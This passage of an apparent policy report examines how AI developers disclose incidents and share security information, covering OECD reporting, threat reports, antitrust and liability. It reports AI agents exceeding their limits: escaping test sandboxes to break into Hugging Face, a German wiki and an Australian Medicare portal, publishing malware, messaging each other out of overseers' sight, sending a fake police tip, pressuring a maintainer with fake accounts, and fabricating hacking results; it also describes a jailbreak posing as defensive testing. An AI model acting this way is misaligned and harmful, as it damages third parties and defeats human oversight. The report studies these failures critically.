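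Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all cited the Forum's agreement in their answers about sharing. The Forum had announced it only about three weeks earlier, so the companies could hardly have used it much. Their signatures show that they had a new channel for sharing information, but not that they had sent anything through it.

Anthropic answered most questions by naming a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. This avoids repetition, but Anthropic can change the website at any time. The hub page *Voluntary Commitments* now refers to Anthropic's compliance with SB 53, a California law that took effect in 2026, so readers who follow the 2025 report's directions find text written after the report. When asked whether it keeps records of its response to incidents, Anthropic pointed to a section on monitoring after release, which explains, among other things, how outsiders can report flaws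 to Anthropic through an online form or a bounty programme.

### The OECD's analysis and the second round

In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* The OECD's summary of it, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes companies building AI into their existing management structures, with special committees, board oversight and incident response plans. It also mentions "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". The summary gives no example of such a failure, and there was no earlier round of reports to compare with these to see whether companies had become more willing to share.

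The analysis is more informative about who receives information. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A business customer may therefore learn of a problem that the public never hears about. Most organisations dealt with academics and governments, but fewer had developed ties with civil society.

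The answers are difficult to compare. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) attributes the wide variation between reports partly to the questionnaire's loose structure. Participants asked for clearer guidance and a shared glossary, but strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, which they thought would penalise honesty. Their concern was reasonable, since a company that admitted three incidents could easily rank below one that admitted none.

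The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It is simpler, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that build or use applications. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft helped develop it through an informal OECD-led task force. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the new version still asks about organisations' "practices and policies" in areas such as incident reporting. The OECD plans a second analysis, based on reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

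Of the 35 second-round reports, 31 appeared together on 2 October, weeks after the public had learned about the summer's incidents in other ways. Anthropic had disclosed on its website on 30 July that Claude models had entered real computer systems without authorisation in three cases, which it mentioned again a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In early September, after a news report about a German site, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Anthropic's second report is labelled as covering the second quarter, which ended a month before its July disclosure.

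The OECD records individual incidents in a separate database, its incident monitor. The monitor's entry on the three Claude cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by AI. The 2025 questionnaire did not ask companies to comment on the monitor's entries about them. Such a question would be easy to add and would give companies a reason to discuss events that are already public.

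### Is a description of procedures worth having?

Several organisations told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and had got technical, legal and executive staff talking to one another. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists similar benefits. A company that has decided in advance who takes charge will probably respond faster to an incident such as a break-in.

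The reports are also useful to outsiders. OpenAI has stated publicly that it reviews significant incidents, looks for the root cause and keeps the records for audits. If one of its models causes serious harm, a regulator or journalist can ask for that review, and it would be awkward for OpenAI to admit that none exists. Smaller developers can adopt procedures from larger ones.

A developer that had twenty serious incidents in a year could truthfully give the same answers as one that had none. Similarly, a company that says it tells others about incidents "when appropriate" may have done so every week or never, and the phrase comes almost word for word from the Hiroshima code. The reports are reasonably good evidence that the four companies had procedures for incidents in 2025, but they are almost no help in judging whether the companies told anyone what had gone wrong.

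Two more questions would fix much of this: how many events in the past year met the OECD's definition of an incident, and how many of those did the organisation report to an authority or another developer? Totals alone would not reveal trade secrets. The bigger problem is that filing is voluntary. Meta and xAI already don't file, and a company with an embarrassing total could decline to file too.

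## What have developers told the public about misuse and incidents?

The Hiroshima questionnaire asks companies how they deal with incidents, but not what has gone wrong. The public learns about particular incidents from what developers choose to publish, and sometimes from victims, journalists and members of parliament. Developers write most readily about outsiders who misuse their models. In the summer and autumn of 2026, several also had to explain why their own models had broken into other people's computers.

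### Threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish threat reports, which describe people who misused AI and how the company responded. OpenAI usually collects several cases in one report every few months. By its own count, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. It also publishes reports on single cases, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

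That case has separate sections on the people behind the campaign, their use of AI, their other activity and the campaign's effect. ChatGPT users in Russia had been promoting the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website had copied academic work credited to the wrong people and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had reached relatively few people. The section on effect is useful because a list of everything the operators tried could make them look more successful than they were.

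Anthropic has published at longer intervals. Its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers extortion, North Koreans who got remote jobs by fraud, ransomware for sale and several other schemes. The extortion case fills seven pages, but a Chinese group that used Claude at nearly every stage of its attacks gets only one. A September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*, covers many more groups. Malpedia, a German research institute's catalogue of malicious software, tags that report with 37 of the labels Anthropic gives to the groups it tracks.

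Google and Microsoft also sell security services, so they can sometimes see what attackers do on a victim's network as well as what those attackers type into a chatbot. In January 2025, Google's threat researchers published a survey of how state-backed groups used Gemini, and they published further reports that November and in February 2026. The February report, which also covered distillation, came with threat indicators for registered users of Google's security service. Microsoft publishes an annual review of digital threats and writes up individual cases in between.

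One of Microsoft's cases, *SesameOp* (2025), is a rare public example of one developer warning another. Microsoft's investigators found malicious software that sent its commands through an OpenAI service, where they looked like ordinary traffic. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled the account and access key that the attacker seemed to have used. The post names the recipient of the warning and describes its response, details that the Frontier Model Forum has never given for any exchange between its members. But Microsoft was reporting an attacker found on a customer's network, which is easier than reporting a weakness in its own model.

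### Two attacks that used Claude

In the extortion case of August 2025, one hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, to steal data and threaten its owners. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The hacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a detector for similar activity and gave technical indicators to partners it did not name.

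Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, described a second, more alarming case. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. According to a client summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group persuaded Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity company on defensive tests, then directed it at about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

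The attackers got into only a few of their targets. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or made them up, for instance by claiming to have found login details that did not work. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It described the campaign publicly about two months after detecting it.

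Many security researchers were unimpressed. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported in November 2025 that most of the criticism concerned the lack of threat indicators that other companies could look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same criticism and expected existing defences to catch the open-source tools that the attackers had mostly used. Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information. It corrected its first announcement, which had said the attack made thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands in total, often several per second.

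The researchers had a good point, because a bank that read the report learned that such attacks were possible but could not check whether this group had attacked it too. The closest Anthropic came to a reply was the report's statement that it had already directly notified the organisations it knew to be affected. That protects the victims Anthropic could identify, but any it missed had no indicators to search for. Indicators lose their value quickly once attackers know that defenders have them, but these attackers had already lost their accounts and presumably knew that Anthropic had noticed them.

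The general description was still worth publishing. It could teach other developers that an attacker might split an operation into tasks that each look like legitimate security work, and they could adjust their monitoring to look for the pattern across tasks.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In threat reports, developers describe how they caught other people misusing their models. OpenAI had to report on its own models after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it published an unusually detailed account.

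There were several early warnings. OpenAI acknowledged in August that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that an intruder had taken over the internal software store with administrator rights.

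According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders of the July response did not realise how much the messages between agents mattered. The company told JFrog, which makes the software behind the store, about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day. That allowed JFrog to repair the flaw, but no other AI developer learned that agents in a sealed test might organise themselves and get out. Some people inside OpenAI who needed that information had not received it either.

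The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found an OpenAI server, so the two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July.

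In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate for what the agents did inside OpenAI, but OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face by comparing evidence with that company, seven days after the intrusion had ended according to OpenAI's timeline.

The July statement did not mention the agents' messages or the warnings of May and June. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. OpenAI disclosed the rest in its long account of 26 August, including that it already had a system for monitoring what its models write as they reason but had not been running it on these tests. The company concluded that the August version of this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

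It makes sense for a company to give a short notice early and a fuller report later, since the victim and other developers can act on the notice while the company works on the report. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) questioned how independent the outside review by METR and Redwood Research had been, citing reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the review.

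### The wiki and the Medicare portal

OpenAI handled two other cases very differently. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, found that the events closely paralleled those that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks.

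OpenAI said it had classified the two events differently. According to SiliconANGLE, the company treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, which triggered its usual response process and led it to publish the next day. It regarded the wiki as another example of misalignment, in which a model does things its developer did not intend. OpenAI had already written about misalignment in research and in the safety notes for GPT-5.6, so it saw no need for a separate announcement. The company acknowledged that misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways, and said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected less seriously.

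Separating security incidents from research findings made sense while misaligned models caused damage only inside the laboratory. When a model affects someone else's website, the developer's classification matters little to the owner. A general description of misbehaving models would not have told the wiki's owner that OpenAI's agents were using the site.

The Medicare case was the most serious failure of notification. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and a government agency called Services Australia runs an online portal with statistics about it. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got past the public part of this portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that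 a minister released in parliament on 23 November:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the event. It had come up in a review of billions of past training and test runs.
- At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- On the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later, agency staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
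- On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- Nine days after OpenAI's email, the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute had been told.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) adds that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, received a report on 15 September. The 84 days in the title are apparently counted from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The actual gap was about 83 days, and at least 29 of those came after OpenAI's security team had recorded the event.

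Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (Gulf News, 2026) reported that the government also objected to the use of a public inbox. The government caused some of the delay, since the warning took more than a week to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office, but a phone call to the right official would probably have shortened the delay.

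OpenAI also told the public less than it had told the agency. Its public statement mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the agent had also written files to the server, which Novaknown treated at the time as an uncorroborated allegation. But in an email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI had told Services Australia that the model created a small test file on the server and read it back. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

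OpenAI could have mentioned the Australian Medicare portal case earlier. Its security team had known about the case for at least two weeks when the company published its long account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. The summary published that day describes in some detail what OpenAI had learned about misaligned agents, but it does not mention Australia.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports his explanation that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts better before it contacted anyone, and had since learned that it is better to give a warning with partial information. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The company deserves credit for reporting something that the victim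 had not noticed.

By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for more cases. The public knows about only a few of those organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed another case, at the New South Wales parks service, the week before the hearing, and Kwon promised to notify any others "promptly and directly".

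### Anthropic's cases

Two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day the search had found three incidents. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

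All three happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, Claude did have access and ended up attacking real organisations.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after identifying the company as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for about an hour, and the software ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to gain further access. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped on its own after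 identifying the target as real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, but by the time it published it had reached only two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. It also told the operators of the public software site about the malicious package and gave them the indicators. Anthropic published a week after the search began.

Anthropic's account is detailed enough for readers to dispute its interpretation. Anthropic argued that the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude believed it was taking part in an exercise. This is plausible for much of what happened, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its test runs that the target was real, yet this did not lead it to stop. Anthropic also noted that its newest model had behaved best, but warned that three isolated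 cases were not a proper comparison.

Anthropic's first search missed a case because it covered only transcripts that seemed to involve internet access, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later searched 481 million transcripts and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January 2026. By this time Anthropic was most worried about the recklessness of Mythos 5, a less reassuring conclusion than the one it had offered in July. It said it had notified everyone affected in the four cases, all of which involved tests built by the same outside firm.

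On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that during a test one of its models had used the Philadelphia police's online form to send an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". The tip must therefore have been sent around August, just after Anthropic had resolved to monitor its tests more closely. Sending the tip involved no hacking, so a search for hacking alone could easily have missed it.

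### When each side found out

The table dates each step as far as the companies' statements and press reports allow. Meta's case is the least documented. Mascellino, writing about the September accord, mentions that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident, but Meta does not appear to have published a timeline comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

| Case | Event | Developer found it | Told the affected party | Told a government | Became public |
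|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | Date not public | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Earlier in 2026; exact date not public | Date not public | Date not public | Date not public | Early September, through Reuters |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August; exact date not public | 10 September | The same email | 24 September, by the prime minister |
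| Anthropic: first three cases | April at the earliest; exact dates not public | 23–24 July | 27 July; one organisation not yet reached on 30 July | Date not public | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January; exact date not public | Date not public | Date not public | Date not public | By late September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | Around August; exact date not public | Date not public | Date not public | The affected party was a police force; date not public | 9 October |
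| Meta: testing incident | Date not public | Date not public | Date not public | Date not public | By late September |

"Date not public" in the column on governments does not mean that a developer told a government in private. It may have told nobody.

The delays came from slow detection or slow disclosure. In Anthropic's first three cases, nearly all the time passed before anyone at the company knew, and it told the victims within four days of finding out. Better monitoring would have helped those victims most. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for about a month and did not tell the agency. A pledge to share information can shorten only the delay after a company detects a problem.

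### The UK institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and its protections against hacking switched off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute and Anthropic both published accounts of the incident in October.

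The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm had resulted. Its staff then replayed the scenario with changes. When they told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often, even though it often answered in separate questioning that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

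These replays weaken the explanation Anthropic gave in July for its own cases. It had stressed that Claude mistook real systems for parts of an exercise, but correcting that mistake made no difference in the institute's test. The two situations differed, and Anthropic's July account covered three models rather than one, but a false belief evidently does not explain everything Mythos 5 did. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

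This is the only case in which outsiders have both a developer's account and a government's account of the same model's behaviour. The two organisations had different reasons to be embarrassed, since Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had connected it to the internet without its usual protections. The public still had to wait about three months. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 asked developers to inform governments, but they seem not to cover what a government should disclose when its own test goes wrong.

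### Did any warning go through a pledged channel?

OpenAI's July statement, its August summary and Anthropic's July account list whom the companies told: the organisations their models had broken into, the makers of flawed software, outside investigators and the public. None of the three mentions sending a warning through the Frontier Model Forum or notifying any government body, including CAISI, the US testing centre.

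OpenAI and Anthropic may have used those channels without saying so. Both work closely with CAISI and belong to the Forum, and it would be surprising if nobody at either company had discussed the Hugging Face break-in with someone at a rival. But both were trying to show that they had responded responsibly, so they would probably have mentioned a timely warning to the rest of the industry. Most likely, they sent no early warning through these channels, or sent one too late to be worth mentioning.

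Publication can satisfy some of the pledges, so it would be odd to fault OpenAI or Anthropic for publishing their accounts instead of sharing them only with five competitors. OpenAI's post of 21 July reached every kind of recipient listed in the Hiroshima code at once, one day after the company had worked out what happened. Anthropic's account did the same and included more detail about the models' behaviour.

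OpenAI's handling of the Medicare case does not fit well with the pledges. The company stayed silent for a month after its security team had recorded the event, which is hard to describe as working towards responsible sharing, and Kwon did not try to defend that silence before the committee. OpenAI could argue that the 83-day delay broke no pledge, because the Hiroshima code sets no deadline and paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments refers to a company's home government, which for OpenAI is the United States. Kwon and Anthropic's Dave Orr both told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents.

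None of the clauses names the owners of affected systems as recipients, though they most needed a warning in 2026. Hugging Face is still covered as part of the AI industry, and Services Australia as part of a government. The owner of the German wiki would have to count as a member of the public. The White House text promises the public nothing, and the Hiroshima code promises only "relevant information".

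### One disclosure led to others

Publication led other companies to look for similar events. Hugging Face published first, on 16 July, which gave OpenAI a public event to compare with its own alerts a few days later. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and gave OpenAI's announcement of 21 July as the reason. It also praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

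That appeal was open to every developer, including those outside the Forum, such as xAI. Anthropic also named Irregular as the supplier of the faulty tests, so the firm's other customers could check their own tests. They had reason to, because The Next Web had already described the summer's events as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". It is not known whether Anthropic's appeal led Meta or anyone else to find an incident.

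After OpenAI's cases became public, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned Anthropic, which said it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. According to Bot Mutiny, Orr could not rule out that customers had used Claude in this way, because Anthropic does not keep the data of customers covered by its "zero data retention" policy. The committee probably would not have asked without OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic would then have had little reason to announce that it had found nothing.

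On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, 24 days before the company disclosed it publicly. If they had recognised what it meant and privately warned their counterparts at Anthropic, Anthropic might have found the open internet connection in its own tests more than three weeks sooner. A warning then would have come too late to prevent the January break-in or the earliest of the other three, in April. It might have prevented the remaining two, but Anthropic has not published their dates.

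## Why might a developer not share what it knows?

A developer cannot pass on a warning it has not recognised, which is probably why OpenAI did not alert its rivals in June 2026. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about dangers they understand well. Some are legal, and Congress or a regulator could remove them. Others would remain however the law changed, because a company that shares a finding bears the burden while its competitors get most of the benefit.

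### Antitrust law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices, dividing up customers or agreeing to limit production. It also makes company lawyers wary of conversations that could lead to such an agreement. If OpenAI and Google told each other what they planned to charge next month, both could raise their prices without a formal agreement.

US antitrust enforcers have been more lenient about sharing security information. In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a plan by EPRI, the power industry's research institute, for energy companies to share such information. The department expected no harm to competition as long as the companies did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). On 10 April 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the same reasoning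 more widely. They said in a joint statement, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014), that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns".

Antitrust agencies are lenient about sharing threat information partly because it is usually technical and limited in kind. Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* contrasts it with prices, output and business plans. A rival can't learn any of these from a list of internet addresses that attackers use. The agencies also judge such exchanges under the "rule of reason", which the National Law Review describes as weighing an agreement's business purpose against its overall effect on competition. Price-fixing, by contrast, is illegal whatever its purpose.

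A good purpose does not excuse an agreement that suppresses competition. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason to doubt that agencies are ever allowed to accept less competition for the sake of safety.

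Under this approach, a developer that sends a rival the text of a jailbreak runs little antitrust risk. Sharing a test result showing that an unreleased model could help make a biological weapon is riskier, because the rival also learns how good the next product will be. This concern may already have limited cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation, but only on models they had already released. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may hinder similar work on unreleased models. Both companies would have had commercial reasons to withhold those models from each other anyway.

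Developers can tell one another which accounts they suspect of distillation, but if they agree to cut off the same customer, a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott, especially since the customer may be a competitor. It is safer for each company to examine the evidence and decide alone.

### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, but they have withdrawn the general guidelines it drew on, which were published in 2000 and covered collaboration between competitors. They did so in December 2024 because they no longer considered the guidelines reliable, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects. Courts still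 apply the rule of reason. Even a new statement would bind only the agencies, so a customer or competitor could still sue.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection because it is a statute. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or with each other, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Congress gave it a life of ten years and has since kept it going in short stretches:

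- On 30 September 2025 the Act expired.
- Later that autumn Congress extended it to 30 January 2026.
- On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, which also covered the earlier lapse retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.
- A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

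The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long renewal only with new limits on government pressure over online speech. Starks reported in November that 35 business groups had asked Congress to adopt the House version. If the Act lapses again, a company that shares an indicator the next day will not know whether Congress will protect it retroactively.

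It is also uncertain how much information about AI the Act covers. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group that companies use to exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that one could make a good case that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. A warning that a model can help design a pathogen would fit poorly in a law about cyber threats.

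### Guidance or an exemption?

On 4 June 2026 the Forum's director, Meserole, asked a House subcommittee for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share with each other under existing antitrust and export control law. Meserole thought clarity about distillation would be especially valuable. More than a year earlier, the Forum had designed its own agreement to comply with antitrust law, so its lawyers evidently regarded some exchanges as safe, but the request suggests they were less sure about others.

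Two proposals in Congress would go further than guidance. That month Representative Latta offered an amendment that would have exempted good-faith exchanges about AI security risks from antitrust law (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In July Senators Schiff and Banks introduced a narrower bill, which would give companies an "affirmative defense" (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026). A company would still have to answer a lawsuit, and would normally have to prove that it had cooperated in good faith and only to deal with a covered risk. Senator Banks's office (2026) stressed that price-fixing and monopolisation would remain illegal.

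The debate then became tied to a much more controversial idea, an agreement among developers to slow down. Latta's amendment had also covered exchanges meant to coordinate delays. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

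These objections have little force against sharing a jailbreak, because a warning about a flaw leaves every company free to compete, whereas an agreement to delay new models keeps products from customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts about slowdowns, and even for those, most of the experts who answered opposed an exemption and thought guidance would be enough. Some recommended the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a plan. EPRI got one in 2000, and the Forum could ask for one about its own agreement.

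Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that company lawyers' antitrust worries get in the way of security contacts between developers. This is plausible but hard to measure, since an abandoned exchange leaves no public record. But without any new law, Anthropic briefed rivals in 2024, all six Forum members signed an agreement, and three of them reportedly pooled evidence on distillation. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also finds that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. Antitrust is therefore a fair explanation for caution about unreleased models and joint bans, but it does little to explain why a developer would keep a jailbreak from an affected competitor. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the Senate bill partly because companies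 would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (statement published by Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

### Liability and government records

A written warning shows that its author knew about a danger. Suppose a developer tells CAISI in March that its model sometimes helps with a type of malware, and a hospital is attacked with that type of malware in May. The hospital's lawyers would want to use the March warning as evidence against the developer. A rival that receives a warning and does nothing can no longer claim that it didn't know, either. Companies also fear that sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

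The main evidence that this fear affects behaviour is that one developer was reportedly advised not to work with the government on weapons tests. The 2015 Act partly addresses the fear. It limits liability for sharing and ensures that a company does not give up legal privileges by doing so, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* describes. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the Act also has protections concerning regulators' use of the information. Congress could extend these protections to other AI risks, though they would not, and should not, excuse a developer for harm its product caused. Staying silent also carries legal risk, since a jury may be harsher on a company that knew of a flaw and told nobody.

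A company that shares information with a government also has to consider who else might read it later. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal agency records. Existing exemptions cover many business secrets, but officials apply them case by case. The 2015 Act removes this uncertainty for qualifying cyber information by exempting it from disclosure. Meserole had also asked for clarity on this.

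A government can also publish such messages without a request, as an Australian minister did with OpenAI's emails about the Medicare portal. If the emails had stayed secret, the public could not have compared them with OpenAI's statement. A reasonable rule would keep working exploits and trade secrets confidential and allow the rest to be published after a set time.

### Trade secrets and the people who know them

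A developer may have to reveal how its filters work to explain why a jailbreak works. Industry groups often object to compulsory sharing on these grounds. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objected that the bill's auditing and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets". NetChoice's statement gave no example of a secret lost this way.

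Developers can give most useful warnings without revealing secrets. For example, a rival can test a jailbreak on its own model without knowing how the sender's filters work. Where details matter, a contract can limit what the recipient does with them, as the Forum's agreement does. Warnings about capabilities remain a problem, because a developer can't warn a rival about what its next model can do without revealing that secret.

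Confidentiality rules also determine which employees may speak to outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

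Outsiders who have not seen the communications cannot tell which account is right. A company cannot reasonably let every employee decide alone which secrets to share, but an evaluator who hears only what management has approved may not learn of the doubts of the people who ran the tests. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A written agreement between the developer and the evaluator could specify in advance which staff may answer questions, and on what subjects.

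### Export controls

Under US export rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. AI developers employ many foreign researchers and have offices abroad. A company that sends a rival technical details about a restricted model may therefore have to know who will read them.

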